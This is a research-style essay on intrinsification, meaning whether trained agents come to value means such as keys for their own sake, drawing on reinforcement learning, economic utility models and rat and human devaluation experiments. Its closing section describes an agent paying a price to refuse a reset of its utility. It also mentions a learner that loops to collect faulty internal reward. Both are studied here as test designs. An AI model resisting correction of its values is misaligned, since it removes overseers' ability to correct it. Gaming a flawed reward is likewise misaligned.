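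Temporal-difference learning can produce the first stage of intrinsification, in which keys gain value only because they open chests. At this stage, the value of keys is an estimate that the agent would lower if the chests turned out to be empty. Intrinsification is complete only when the value of keys becomes part of the standard the agent uses to judge outcomes.

### A learner that keeps its caregiver's reward

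Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, built a learner with a standard of this kind to explain why children keep doing what their caregivers encouraged when nobody is there to encourage them. The simulated learner moves around a small grid with obstacles and a green square. Each step forward carries a penalty of 0.045. The only reward is 0.4, which a caregiver gives the learner whenever it reaches the green square. After 6,000 rounds, the caregiver leaves.

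An ordinary reinforcement learner soon stops going to the square. Given the rewards that remain, it is right to stop, because a four-step trip now carries a penalty of 0.18 and earns no reward. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner still treat this as a failure, because people don't abandon what they were taught so easily.

Their alternative learner has an additional network that learns to predict the caregiver's reward while the caregiver is present. When the caregiver leaves, the prediction replaces the missing reward. The learner's utility is

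U = Rₑ + P × Rₛ + (1 − P) × Rᵢ

where Rₑ is what the environment gives or takes, Rₛ is the caregiver's reward, and Rᵢ is the stored version of it. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. This learner keeps going to the green square just as successfully as one whose caregiver stays. If the stored reward is accurate, a four-step trip is now worth about 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22 to it. An observer who counted only what the environment provides would record a loss of 0.18. The learner is not out of date about the caregiver, since the formula switches to the stored reward precisely because the caregiver has gone.

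A learner can persist in its old behaviour without having stored a reward. In another of their experiments, learners trained in grids with one obstacle were tested in grids with five. One learner could not update after the caregiver left, but it still had some success by following its old policy. The learner with the stored reward had another 6,000 rounds to practise, guided only by that reward. It did significantly better than the frozen learner, and its results did not differ significantly from those of a learner that still received the caregiver's real reward. A stored reward lets an agent learn new ways of getting the same thing, beyond repeating the actions it has stored.

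An agent may also have no way to discover that its stored reward is wrong. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the additional network on only a twelfth of the data, the learner earned more internal reward after the caregiver left but reached the caregiver's goal, the green square, less often. It had learned to go round in loops, which raised its current utility because the faulty network rewarded them.

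The paper's closest case to the key collector is a version with two players. A boulder blocks the other player's path, and the caregiver rewards the learner when the other player reaches the square. The learner with a stored reward goes on helping after the caregiver leaves. But the paper notes that a real caregiver might well praise the learner as soon as it moved the boulder. Unless the learner could work out why, it would learn that moving boulders was the goal.

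Rong and Kleiman-Weiner did not run that experiment. In their experiments, the learner's utility included the caregiver's reward from the beginning, so no means became an end. They also built the switch to the stored reward into the learner. Their results show how an agent with a stored reward behaves, but not whether ordinary training would produce such an agent.

### Do learned drives stay instrumental?

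Ngo thinks that strategies tend to crystallise. An agent adopts a strategy because it serves some early value, the strategy hardens, and the agent then develops further strategies to serve that one. He finds it misleading to divide goals into terminal and instrumental ones, and more informative to ask which goals are easy to replace and which have power over others. An old motive may look fundamental only because so much else depends on it. *Value systematization* slightly more cautiously defines strategies as means that an agent will typically discard when they stop being useful, though Ngo adds that he doesn't think motivations divide cleanly into ends and means.

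The essay *managed vs unmanaged agency* suggests how an agent might keep pursuing a means that no longer serves its purpose. Someone who wants caffeine decides to get coffee, finds that the coffee machine is broken, and settles for tea. Whatever part of the person was pursuing coffee now has to stop. The essay argues that a process that steers towards a target will by default keep doing so, and stops only if the goal it serves keeps it under control. This control comes in degrees, so a drive can be partly independent of the goal that created it.

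One objection is that many people work for years at jobs they took for the money and never come to love the work. If usefulness and repetition were enough to turn a means into an end, this would be rare. People also fall in love with activities the first time they try them, before the activity has been useful for anything. These cases count against the idea that all wants begin as strategies, or that all successful strategies become wants, but they don't show that a means never becomes an end. A worker in a tedious job also gets daily reminders that the work itself is unpleasant, while picking up a key takes so little effort that the agent gets few such reminders.

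Another objection is that an agent that can already take up a subgoal and then drop it would need no new ability to treat keys the same way. *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing Than Terminal Goals* describes a baker who needs cocoa powder for a cake but would not smash the eggs in the rush to the shop, because the cocoa matters only for the cake. The essay observes that any general-purpose mind needs to be able to handle subgoals like this.

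Whether training would favour such flexibility depends partly on how varied the training is. Suppose a share q of mazes contain chests, and the agent loses κ whenever it checks for chests before fetching a key. An agent that always fetches the key loses 0.1 in each maze without chests, or (1 − q) × 0.1 on average, so checking first is better if κ is less than that. When half the mazes have chests, κ must be below 0.05, but when 99% have them, it must be below 0.001. Varied training therefore favours agents that value keys according to what they believe about chests.

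In uniform environments, this calculation favours not checking, but it doesn't favour a new want over a stored action, since either would save the agent the same effort. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that an agent that can't plan far ahead might still benefit from the want, because it can pursue goals that earlier learners found useful without working out what those goals are for.

The two views lead to different predictions about an agent that learns the chests are gone and has time to plan again. If drives stay instrumental, the agent should stop collecting keys, and agents that trained in more varied mazes should stop more reliably. If strategies crystallise, some agents should carry on, especially those that learned to collect keys early and built other strategies on top of it. As agents get better at planning, those that value keys only as a means will waste less effort on useless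 ones, while those that have come to want keys for their own sake will get better at collecting them.

Variety in training also works better for some means than for others. A designer can easily build a maze in which keys are useless, but would find it much harder to create a realistic task in which money, tools or information don't help. Ngo and colleagues similarly say that a wider range of tasks would remove many misleading correlations but might leave the one between reward and acquiring resources. The argument that drives stay instrumental is therefore weakest for the most widely useful means. For example, an agent could treat keys only as a way to open chests and still come to want money for its own sake.

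## Economic models in which utility covers means or changes with experience

People enjoy food for its own sake, although in evolutionary terms eating matters only because it helps them survive and have children. Several economists have asked why natural selection did not produce people who want only descendants and treat food as a means of getting them. Others have modelled tastes that change with what a person has already consumed. These models drop the restriction that stickiness models place on utility, but each keeps something else constant.

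### A bonus that makes up for poor judgement

*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) models an agent that decides once whether to accept an option, such as a chance to eat. The probability that it survives long enough to reproduce is p if it accepts and q if it rejects. The agent doesn't know p or q, but it gets a signal about each. It turns both signals into estimates by the same rule, even if one signal is much more reliable than the other.

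The results depend on this limit to what evolution can build in. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that mutation can easily strengthen or weaken a taste for carrots, but would struggle to produce innate knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body.

The model compares the truth with the agent's view of it:

- Δ = p − q is the true advantage of accepting.
- δ is the agent's estimate of p minus its estimate of q.

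Success is worth 1 to the agent and failure 0. Accepting also brings a bonus, b (y in the paper), whether or not the agent succeeds. The agent therefore accepts when b + δ is above 0. If b is 0, the agent eats only because it thinks eating will help it survive, whereas if b is positive, it also likes eating.

Mutations give agents different bonuses, and agents whose bonus leads to more successes come to dominate the population. According to Proposition 1 of the paper, the most successful bonus satisfies

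E{Δ | δ = −b} = 0

The left-hand side is the average true advantage of accepting when the agent's estimate is −b. In those cases b + δ = 0, so the agent is indifferent. The condition therefore means that when the two options look equally attractive to the agent, they should be equally good on average.

The reason is that raising the bonus slightly only affects decisions in which the agent was almost indifferent, turning some narrow rejections into acceptances. If accepting is better on average in those cases, the agent will succeed more often and the larger bonus will spread, but if accepting is worse, a smaller bonus will spread. Neither change helps once the average advantage of accepting in those cases is zero. The proof also assumes that the true advantage of accepting never falls, on average, as the agent's estimate of it rises.

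The best bonus is therefore zero only if the options the agent judges equal are, on average, equally good. In other cases, the agent can misjudge the size of one option's advantage without needing a bonus.

In one of the paper's examples, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent observes it exactly. The true value of q is always 1/3, but the signal about it is pure noise, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The agent takes both signals at face value. When they differ by t, p averages 1/2 + t/2, so

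E{Δ | δ = t} = 1/2 + t/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 + t/2

Putting −b in place of t gives 1/6 − b/2 = 0, so the best bonus is 1/3.

In this example, an agent without the bonus succeeds 50% of the time. The bonus raises its success rate to 52.5%, compared with 55.6% for an agent that knows q. With the bonus, the agent accepts some options it should refuse, but it loses less from these than it would from the good options it would otherwise miss.

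### Why close decisions set the size of the bonus

The bonus corrects the agent's errors in close decisions, so it does not measure how valuable the action usually is. An agent that correctly judges the consequences of a very valuable action needs no bonus for it.

The best bonus can differ between two situations even if accepting has the same average value in both. Samuelson and Swinkels consider a case where q is 1/2 and the signal about it is again noise, while the agent observes p exactly. The best bonus is 1/8 when p ranges evenly from 1/8 to 1, and 3/8 when p ranges evenly from 3/8 to 3/4, although p averages 9/16 in both situations. When p varies widely, a low estimate of the option is more likely to mean that the option is bad, so the agent's judgement should get more weight.

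An agent can overestimate an action's advantage on average and still do better with a bonus for choosing it. Suppose that when the agent estimates the advantage at δ, the true advantage averages 0.1 + 0.5δ. If its estimates average 0.6, the true advantage averages 0.4, so the agent is too optimistic by 0.2 on average. But the best bonus is still 0.2, because the options are equally good on average when the estimate is −0.2. If the estimates were less informative, with 0.1 in place of 0.5, the best bonus would be 1, enough to outweigh almost any unfavorable estimate. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest this is why people cannot choose to go without blinking for more than a few seconds.

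An agent that is right on average about both options may still need an adjustment. In another example, p and q both average 1/4, and so do the agent's signals. But p is usually low and occasionally high, while the signal about q never exceeds 1/2. The agent can therefore be indifferent only when p is below 1/2, and in those cases p averages about 0.18. Accepting is then a mistake on average, so the best bonus is negative, about −0.06.

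If one bonus must serve several situations, utility may also come to depend on options the agent turns down. Suppose the agent's best bonus is 1/8 in the first situation and 3/8 in the second, but it can have only a single bonus of 1/8. A penalty of 1/4 for refusing the option, applied only in the second situation, brings the total push there to 3/8. Samuelson and Swinkels use this to explain why a steak on the table is harder to resist than one in the freezer, and why a dieter might avoid a steakhouse even if she is sure she would order a salad there. Rational inattention can also explain choices that change with the options on offer, but through what people look at.

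The paper's discussion of fear describes a problem similar to the key collector's. Many people remain afraid of a snake after hearing that it is harmless, though few are afraid of mushrooms. Suppose each crossing of a snake-infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of death and otherwise gives no sign of danger. Someone who crosses it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of dying. A poisonous mushroom that kills 2 people in 1,000 makes the rest so ill that they stop eating it. People can therefore rely largely on their own judgement about mushrooms, but selection favours a fear of snakes that reassuring information does not remove.

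### Few children and many meals

Another reason to value means is that final results may be too rare to learn from. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, considers a bandit problem, in which people choose among options with unknown odds and learn from the outcomes. He finds that a utility function based on how outcomes contribute to expected offspring lets people adapt quickly, whatever the odds are.

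*Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) gives a small example in which an inborn liking for a means to offspring helps. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise. Option B produces two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. An individual who cares only about offspring tries each option once, then commits to the one that produced more, or picks at random if they tie. This individual commits to B a third of the time and averages 1.56 offspring from the chosen option. An individual born with a liking for A always chooses A and averages 1.67.

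People have few children but eat thousands of meals, so they can learn much faster which foods satisfy them than which foods lead to more children. But if the odds for A and B were swapped, an individual with an inborn liking for A would be wrong every time, while one who experiments would still be right two times out of three.

### Combining ancestral and local knowledge

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, ask why people care about food and not only about offspring. They answer that the choice involves both what a long evolutionary history has established, that food is good for survival, and local facts the individual knows, such as where the food is. The individual cannot inherit knowledge of what happened to earlier generations, but selection can shape what the individual wants.

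In their simplest example, fitness falls with the square of the distance between the action, x, and an ideal level that nobody knows exactly. Suppose the action is how much to eat. Ancestral experience points to 10 units, and the individual's own observations point to 6. If the ancestral information is three times as precise, the best choice is three quarters of the way from 6 to 10, which is 9. The individual will choose 9 without knowing anything about the ancestral estimate if their utility is

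U = fitness − 3(x − 10)²

The 3 is the ratio of the two precisions. If both sources were equally precise, the ratio would be 1, and the individual would choose 8. Rayo and Robson prove that adding such a term to fitness leads to the best choice in a much wider class of problems.

Rayo and Robson's result is more optimistic than that of Samuelson and Swinkels, whose agent still makes avoidable mistakes even with the best possible bonus. The results differ because Rayo and Robson assume an individual who handles local information correctly and lacks only the ancestral information, whereas Samuelson and Swinkels assume an agent that misreads its own signals.

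People appear to treat goods other than offspring as ends. Rayo and Robson point out that as incomes rose in modern times, people had fewer children and consumed more of other things. They classify money, however, as a means, which people value for what it buys. They cite Sescousse and colleagues, who found subtle differences between the brain's responses to money and to sex. Rayo and Robson attribute these differences to money's role as a means. The differences are a reason not to read too much into the broad similarity between responses to money and to pleasant tastes.

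These models explain how a bonus can exist from the start, but they don't explain intrinsification, in which an agent comes to value for its own sake something it first valued as a means. Selection favoured a liking for food because eating helps people reproduce, but people need never have wanted food for that reason. A child likes sweet things long before having any view about descendants. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, also criticises the evolutionary explanation, arguing that Robson's accounts leave out useful ideas from other evolutionary research and that including them changes the picture of human behaviour.

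### Tastes that depend on the past

Utility can also change within a lifetime. Pollak's *Habit Formation and Dynamic Demand Functions* (1970) is an early formal treatment of habits in consumption. In a simple linear version, part of what a person consumed in the previous period becomes a requirement, and only consumption above it brings enjoyment.

Suppose a coffee drinker has 10 to spend each week. She spends c on coffee and m on everything else, and her utility is

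log(c − ½ × last week's c) + log(m)

If she maximises this each week without thinking about later weeks, she spends on coffee 5 plus a quarter of what she spent on it the week before. Starting from nothing, she spends 5, then 6.25, then 6.56, and eventually settles at 6.67. If her budget then drops to 6, she spends 4.67, 4.17 and 4.04 over the next three weeks, and eventually settles at 4. An economist could easily mistake this gradual decline for inattention, even though she knows her budget and reconsiders her spending every week.

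Someone who saw only her settled spending would find that she always spends two thirds of her budget on coffee, as if her utility were 2 log(c) + log(m). Pollak's *Habit formation and long-run utility functions* examines when a single function can account for settled behaviour in this way, and finds that this requires a condition on short-run behaviour. Even when such a function exists, it can be a poor guide to what is good for the person. With a budget of 10, the coffee drinker would get more utility every week from spending a steady 5 on coffee than from the 6.67 at which she settles, because half of her coffee spending only meets a requirement created by last week's coffee.

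In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) model a consumer with foresight. Utility at each moment depends on ordinary consumption, consumption of the addictive good, and S, a stock that past consumption builds up and that fades over time. A smoker deciding whether to have a cigarette considers both its price and how a larger S will affect her later enjoyment and earnings. Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now would lead them to consume more later. This requires past consumption to make the next unit more enjoyable, but that may not be enough, because the expected future cost can also rise.

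In this model, two people with identical utility functions can end up with opposite habits. When an addiction is strong, consumption keeps growing if S is above a threshold and falls towards zero if S is below it. Suppose the threshold is 2 and the gap between S and the threshold grows by a fifth each month. After ten months, a person who started at 2.1 is at about 2.6, while one who started at 1.9 is at about 1.4 and on the way to giving up.

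In the maze, the model lets the bonus for keys grow with experience. Suppose each key the agent has ever collected adds 0.02 to its enjoyment of the next one, and each trip still carries a penalty of 0.1. The chests disappear when the agent has collected four keys. The next key is worth 0.08 − 0.1 = −0.02, so an agent that considers only the next trip stops. An agent with foresight carries on because the next four trips are worth −0.02, 0, 0.02 and 0.04, which is a gain overall. Foresight can therefore give an agent a reason to acquire a taste.

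This agent's bonus for keys changes after every trip, but always by the same rule that each key adds 0.02, so whether its utility has changed depends partly on how we describe it. The stock S, like the unobserved skill at enjoying music in Stigler and Becker's account, is useful only if it leads to predictions. Becker and Murphy derive several, including that addicts should respond more to a permanent price change than to a temporary one, and that strong addictions should end abruptly.

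### Changes people do not expect and changes they choose

Selection may favour people who fail to foresee how their utility will change. *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) assumes that the brain can produce utilities only within a limited range, and that people make mistakes when two options have nearly equal utility. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1, outcomes run from 0 to 100, and people cannot detect differences in utility below 0.05. If utility rises evenly across all outcomes, they miss differences of less than 5 units. If it rises only between 40 and 60, they can detect a 1-unit difference there, but they cannot tell 70 from 80.

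The steep part is therefore most useful around the outcomes a person currently faces, and it should move when their circumstances improve or worsen. But a person who expected it to move would have less reason to pursue an improvement. In Robson and Samuelson's model, selection solves this problem by giving people one utility function for making choices and another for experiencing the results. They link this to Schkade and Kahneman's finding that people expect to be much happier in California, but Californians are no happier than anyone else.

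Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, go furthest in letting wants change, since people in their model choose what to value. A person adopts a worldview, which determines how much utility each action brings, and can later replace it. When considering a change, the person judges future actions partly by the worldview they would then hold and partly by the one they hold now:

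(1 − v) × utility under the new worldview + v × utility under the current one

Here v is between 0 and 1, and a person with a low v has a flexible mindset. Suppose an agent could give itself the bonus of 0.3 for keys after the chests have gone, when the maze has nothing else for it to enjoy. Each key would be worth 0.2 under the new worldview and is worth −0.1 under the current one. The agent would choose to adopt the bonus and collect keys rather than do nothing if 0.2(1 − v) − 0.1v is above 0, which means v is below 2/3.

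Bernheim and colleagues also show that a person may move towards a new worldview in stages. If one worldview makes every action more enjoyable than another does, someone attached to the less enjoyable one may adopt a series of mixtures of the two before reaching the more enjoyable one. In another result, people who wrongly expect each new worldview to be permanent do not cycle between worldviews, and they eventually stop changing.

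All of these models allow something that a stickiness model rules out, but they also need a constant part to produce predictions:

| Model | What can differ or change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved bonus (Samuelson and Swinkels) | An action can have utility of its own | The agent's utility during its life |
| Ancestral information (Rayo and Robson) | An action can have utility of its own | The individual's utility during their life |
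| Habit formation | Enjoyment depends on past consumption | The rule connecting the two |
| Rational addiction | Enjoyment depends on past consumption, and people plan for this | The rule, which people know |
| Decision and experienced utility (Robson and Samuelson) | Utility shifts after an early outcome | The rule for the shift |
| Chosen preferences | People replace their worldview | What each worldview values |

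For a learned agent, the equivalent would be a rule that connects its training to its later preferences. Economists studying addiction can propose such a rule and test it on many consumers. An observer of a single trained agent may not know how its bonus for keys came about, and cannot assume that the agent foresaw or chose it.

### How far training resembles natural selection

Training by reward resembles the process in Samuelson and Swinkels's model. Both adjust a limited agent's valuations from outside, according to how well the agent performs. If the agent misjudges its prospects, placing extra value on a means to its goal could improve its performance.

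Suppose an agent in training is too pessimistic about keys. Whenever it thinks a trip is worth t, after the cost of 0.1, the trip is really worth t + 0.2 on average. Proposition 1 then gives a best bonus of 0.2, because a trip the agent values at −0.2 is really worth 0 on average. The chests then disappear, and the agent learns this for certain. It correctly judges that a trip is now worth −0.1, but the bonus that corrected its pessimism in training raises this to 0.1, so it keeps collecting keys even though it knows the chests are gone.

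The condition in Proposition 1 averages over the situations in which selection took place, so it applies to that particular environment. If those situations change, the best bonus can become harmful. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of the urge to put on fat before winter, which people with a secure food supply have good reason to resist. Rayo and Robson accept that utility shaped among hunter-gatherers may no longer serve reproduction, notably because of contraception. Similarly, a bonus that raised an agent's reward in its training mazes may lower it elsewhere, and neither model implies that the bonus is useful to anyone now.

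Another difficulty is that the theorems describe an optimum, which training may not reach. Robson and Samuelson say that evolution does not literally solve a maximisation problem, but they think studying the best utility function is a good approximation if mutation supplies a rich enough variety of types. Samuelson and Swinkels's assumptions also ensure that a series of small improvements leads to the best bonus, but nothing guarantees this in training. In the example where the best bonus is 1/3, a bonus of 0.2 gives a success rate of 52.1% instead of 52.5%, so training could easily leave an agent with either.

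The comparison also depends on how hard it is to improve the agent's judgement. In the evolutionary model, selection adjusts the bonus because it cannot give the agent a separate rule for reading each signal. Training can change a network's estimates as well as its valuations, and may teach it to read each signal differently. If the pessimistic agent learned to judge keys correctly during training, its best bonus would fall to zero. Training might then remove an existing bonus if the wasted trips reduced its reward enough. Samuelson and Swinkels's argument for a bonus therefore applies best to consequences that an agent still judges badly when its training ends.

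## Tests that separate an outdated habit or belief from a changed utility

Watching an agent collect useless keys doesn't reveal why it collects them. Economists have the same difficulty with people. Block and Marschak pointed out in 1960 that someone who sometimes picks one of two attractive objects and sometimes the other may be unable to perceive how they differ, or may perceive the difference clearly and like them almost equally. *Measuring and Modeling Attention* (Caplin, 2016) is a review of research on attention organized around this point. A shopper who takes an orange rather than an apple has shown a preference only if she noticed the apples, and ordinary sales records don't include what she noticed.

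### Choices in known states

Caplin recommends recording choices together with facts that the observer knows and the chooser may not. Ernst Weber did this in 1834, when he randomly put the heavier of two weights in one hand or the other and asked people what they perceived. In the maze, the observer would record how often the agent fetches a key when there are chests and when there are none.

The earlier agent started out 60% confident that a maze had chests, and it was 73.1% sure of being right whenever it acted. If 60% of the mazes do have chests, the observer will record them in 73.1% of the mazes where the agent fetched the key and in 26.9% of those where it left the key alone.

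Caplin and Daniel Martin showed that an agent that makes the best use of what it has learned must satisfy a condition called "no improving action switches". Across all the occasions when the agent chose a given action, no other action would have given it more utility on average. Here a right choice is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. When the agent left the key, leaving it was worth 0.731 on average, and fetching it would have been worth 0.269 plus any bonus for keys. A bonus above 0.462 would have made the agent fetch those keys too. The agent's initial confidence resembled a bonus of 0.93 in the choice formula, but these data rule out a bonus that large, though not one of 0.3.

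Caplin and Mark Dean derived another condition, which compares choices across several problems. Suppose an agent is right 88.1% of the time when a correct choice is worth 1, but only 73.1% of the time when it is worth 2. Its total payoff is 0.881 + 1.462 = 2.343. If it swapped its attention between the two problems, it would get 0.731 + 1.762 = 2.493 for the same mental effort. No assumption about how much effort attention takes can explain that pattern, so either the agent distributes its attention badly or the observer is wrong about what a correct choice is worth to it. People in Caplin and Dean's experiments broadly behaved as rational inattention predicts.

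These calculations assume that the agent's prior belief matches how often chests really occur, which isn't true of an out-of-date agent. If every chest disappears and the agent keeps fetching keys, an observer who uses the true frequency will conclude that its bonus is at least 1, even if it has no bonus and doesn't know the chests are gone. The observer therefore needs to measure or control the agent's beliefs. Caplin gives an example from finance. Camelia Kuhnen asked people for their beliefs about an investment as its results came in, and found that losses made them unusually pessimistic. Without the data on beliefs, their choices might have looked like a special dislike of losing.

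### What no record of behaviour can settle

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone cannot reveal what an agent wants, even to an observer who already knows what the agent would do in every situation. The paper divides the explanation of behaviour into a reward function R, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. A pair fits the agent's behaviour π if p(R) = π. The paper proves that every reward function fits every pattern of behaviour, given a suitable planner, because one possible planner ignores R and always produces π.

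At least four explanations fit the key collector equally well:

- It wants chests and plans with outdated information.
- It wants nothing and follows a fixed rule to collect keys.
- It wants to do exactly what it does, and it plans perfectly.
- It wants to avoid doing what it does, and it always picks the worst available action.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. The last three explanations need little more than a description of the behaviour itself, so they are close to the simplest possible. The first also has to specify which actions are mistakes. The result depends on using a reasonable programming language, and the claim that believable explanations are more complex is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments.

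An agent's response to a test is also behaviour, so the result applies to every test in this section. Each test needs an assumption about how the agent plans, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption because observation alone cannot supply it. Some of these assumptions are more believable than others. Suppose the agent also collects coloured stones, and stops as soon as it learns that they have become worthless. If it then gets the same news about keys and keeps collecting them, a general inability to use news is a poor explanation for why it continues.

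### Free information and worthless outcomes

The simplest test is to tell the agent that the chests are gone, making the news effortless to process and impossible to miss. If the agent takes in the news, plans again and still collects keys, the reason can't be the effort of paying attention or an outdated belief. If the news doesn't prompt it to reconsider, it could still be repeating a stored action. The test is less informative if the agent stops collecting keys, since an agent with a small bonus for keys may also stop.

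After offering the information, the observer has to check that the agent received it, because people sometimes avoid knowledge that would upset them. Caplin mentions models in which people at risk of Huntington's disease reject information about it for this reason. An agent that declines to look may therefore be avoiding an answer it would dislike rather than one it has no use for.

Outcome devaluation makes an outcome worthless but leaves the route to it intact. In the maze, keys would still open chests, but the contents would no longer be worth having. Adams and Dickinson (1981) did this with hungry rats in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. The rats pressed a lever for one food and received another food regardless of what they did. Adams and Dickinson then gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned and a control group an aversion to the free food. In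 the test, the rats could press the lever but received no food, so they could not learn anything new about the consequences of pressing it.

In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed the lever less. Both groups had acquired aversions of similar strength, so a general loss of appetite cannot explain the difference. The rats seem to have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food.

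Persistence after devaluation is harder to interpret. *Stimulus control of habits* describes another experiment, in which rats had learned to avoid sucrose pellets after lithium chloride made them ill. These rats ate fewer pellets than the control rats but pressed the lever just as much when pressing produced no pellets. Once pressing produced pellets again, they pressed less than the controls. In the first test, the rats kept pressing out of habit for food they no longer wanted, so devaluation alone cannot identify a changed utility.

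The second test doesn't separate habit from changed utility either. A rat acting from habit would press less once bad consequences had weakened the habit. A rat that had come to enjoy pressing might also press less if each press now brought food that disgusted it.

Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) found in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* that an outdated valuation can also produce persistence. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, pulling a chain and pressing a lever or the reverse, with sugar solution as the reward. Half the rats received an injection that made them ill immediately after their only session with sugar. The others received it six hours later, when they were unlikely to connect the illness with the sugar.

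In a test without sugar the next day, the rats whose illness had been immediate performed the second action less than the others, but the first action just as often. In a second experiment, all the rats became ill straight after the session, and half of them then tasted sugar again before the test. Tasting it again reduced the first action but had no further effect on the second.

The illness had therefore already changed how the rats responded to sugar, but the first action still depended on an old valuation that the rats could update only by tasting sugar again. An observer who tested only that action would have concluded that the rats still wanted sugar.

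The animal result closest to the key collector comes from *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, which divides 48 rats by whether they tended to approach a signal that sugar was coming or the place where it would arrive. After an injection gave rats an aversion to sugar, they approached the place less but kept approaching the signal. The signal may have become attractive in itself, as keys might, or approaching it may have been a stored response, and devaluation does not distinguish between these explanations.

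### Five failed attempts to create habits

One might assume that an agent which persists after long training is acting from habit, because rats become less sensitive to devaluation after extensive practice. In people, the evidence is weaker. An earlier experiment by Tricomi and colleagues, with 31 participants, found that people who trained for three days persisted more than those who trained for one. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five attempts to produce such an effect, all of which failed:

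| Task | Participants | Shorter and longer training | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | The experimenters disconnected one shock device |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | They removed one earpiece |
| Press a key to earn coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | They announced that some coins now cost points |
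| Press a key to earn snacks (New York) | 64 | 1,897 or 8,642 presses on average | Participants ate their fill of one snack |
| Press a key to earn snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | 2,105 or 11,407 presses on average | Participants ate their fill of one snack |

In the shock experiment, participants cut their responses to the harmless signal by 74% and to the dangerous one by only 2%. They were also fairly confident that the disconnected device was safe, with ratings averaging 86 and 83 out of 100 in the two groups. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect of training (p = 0.062), but the group with the most practice did not differ from the group with the least. The last two experiments were attempts to repeat Tricomi and colleagues' study.

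People kept responding to some extent for outcomes they no longer valued, especially in the snack experiments. In New York, participants with one day of training had averaged about three presses a second. After eating their fill of one snack, they said they wanted it much less than the other snack, yet their pressing for it slowed by only 0.24 presses a second. This looks like a habit, but pressing took almost no effort, and the instructions allowed them to press as much as they liked.

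A further test in Amsterdam supports that explanation. De Wit and colleagues told participants to respond only for the snack they preferred and showed each signal for less than a second. Over 27 presentations of each signal, participants pressed about 22 times for the preferred snack and fewer than 3 times for the other. A strong habit should have produced more errors under that time pressure.

These failures don't show that people can't form habits. de Wit and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have been too short, and they cite a diary study in which forming a habit took 66 days on average. More recent experiments have had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that people who trained for longer on a phone game became less sensitive to devaluation, although the most engaged players were more likely to keep adjusting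 to it. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a task that produces inflexible responses within about an hour, but its first version required excluding about half the participants.

Repetition alone therefore does not explain persistence, which can also come from weak planning. *When can an AI agent serve as a model of human psychopathology* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes a way to tell these causes apart in an artificial agent. If habit is responsible, the agent should persist only after long training, know which action earns which outcome, and stop persisting when the experimenter silences the pathway from cue to response. If weak planning is responsible, the length of training should matter little, the agent should have poor knowledge of which action earns which outcome, and silencing the pathway should not stop the persistence.

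If the agent's utility had changed, it would know what each action earns and would still collect keys after its habits were silenced, because its planning would lead it to them. This test works only if the agent's planning and habits are separate enough to silence one without the other. But it uses evidence from inside the agent, which an observer who sees only behaviour does not have.

### Spare keys

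An observer can also leave the chests in place and supply more keys than the agent needs, as in the mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests. Outdated information about the chests cannot explain trips to collect the extra keys, because the chests are still there.

Caution can explain some of the spare keys. Suppose each key has a 5% chance of breaking and the agent can't come back for more. A fourth key then has about a 14% chance of opening a chest that would otherwise stay shut, so it is worth fetching if the trip reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. A fifth key has only about a 1% chance of being needed, which is too low to justify the trip. A test therefore needs several spare keys to distinguish wanting keys for their own sake from sensible insurance.

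A fixed rule to pick up keys would also lead to surplus keys. Moving the spare keys further away would reveal such a rule, because the agent would go any distance for them. If the agent instead ignores keys that are too far away, it isn't following a fixed rule, but it could still be relying on an outdated estimate of the keys' value, since such an estimate limits the distance just as a bonus does.

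### Learning without reward

If the agent continues to learn, experience should correct an outdated estimate. The observer can test this by letting the agent collect keys that lead to nothing and watching whether it stops. Stored actions should also weaken as useless trips accumulate. If the agent never stops, outdated estimates and stored actions both become unlikely explanations, provided that its learning can change whichever one would be driving its behaviour.

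The test has to be long enough. The earlier agent with an outdated estimate stopped collecting keys only after 21 useless ones. After 10, its estimate would have fallen from 0.8 to about 0.21, and the estimate of an agent with a bonus of 0.3 would have fallen from 1.1 to about 0.51. Both would still be collecting keys, so the observer could not yet tell them apart.

An agent that stops seeking keys as it learns may still have wanted them earlier, because the same learning might have removed the want. An agent can also persist without wanting keys, since some predictions survive any amount of experience, as in Byrnes's example of a fear that triggers its own confirmation. This is why it matters that devaluation experiments withhold the outcome and keep the test short. They measure what the agent had stored before the test, while continued learning shows whether experience can correct it.

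### The price of avoiding a reset

The observer can offer to restore the agent's original utility without changing its knowledge or skills. An agent that still has that utility loses nothing by accepting, but one whose utility has changed may give something up to refuse, because after the reset it would no longer pursue what it now wants.

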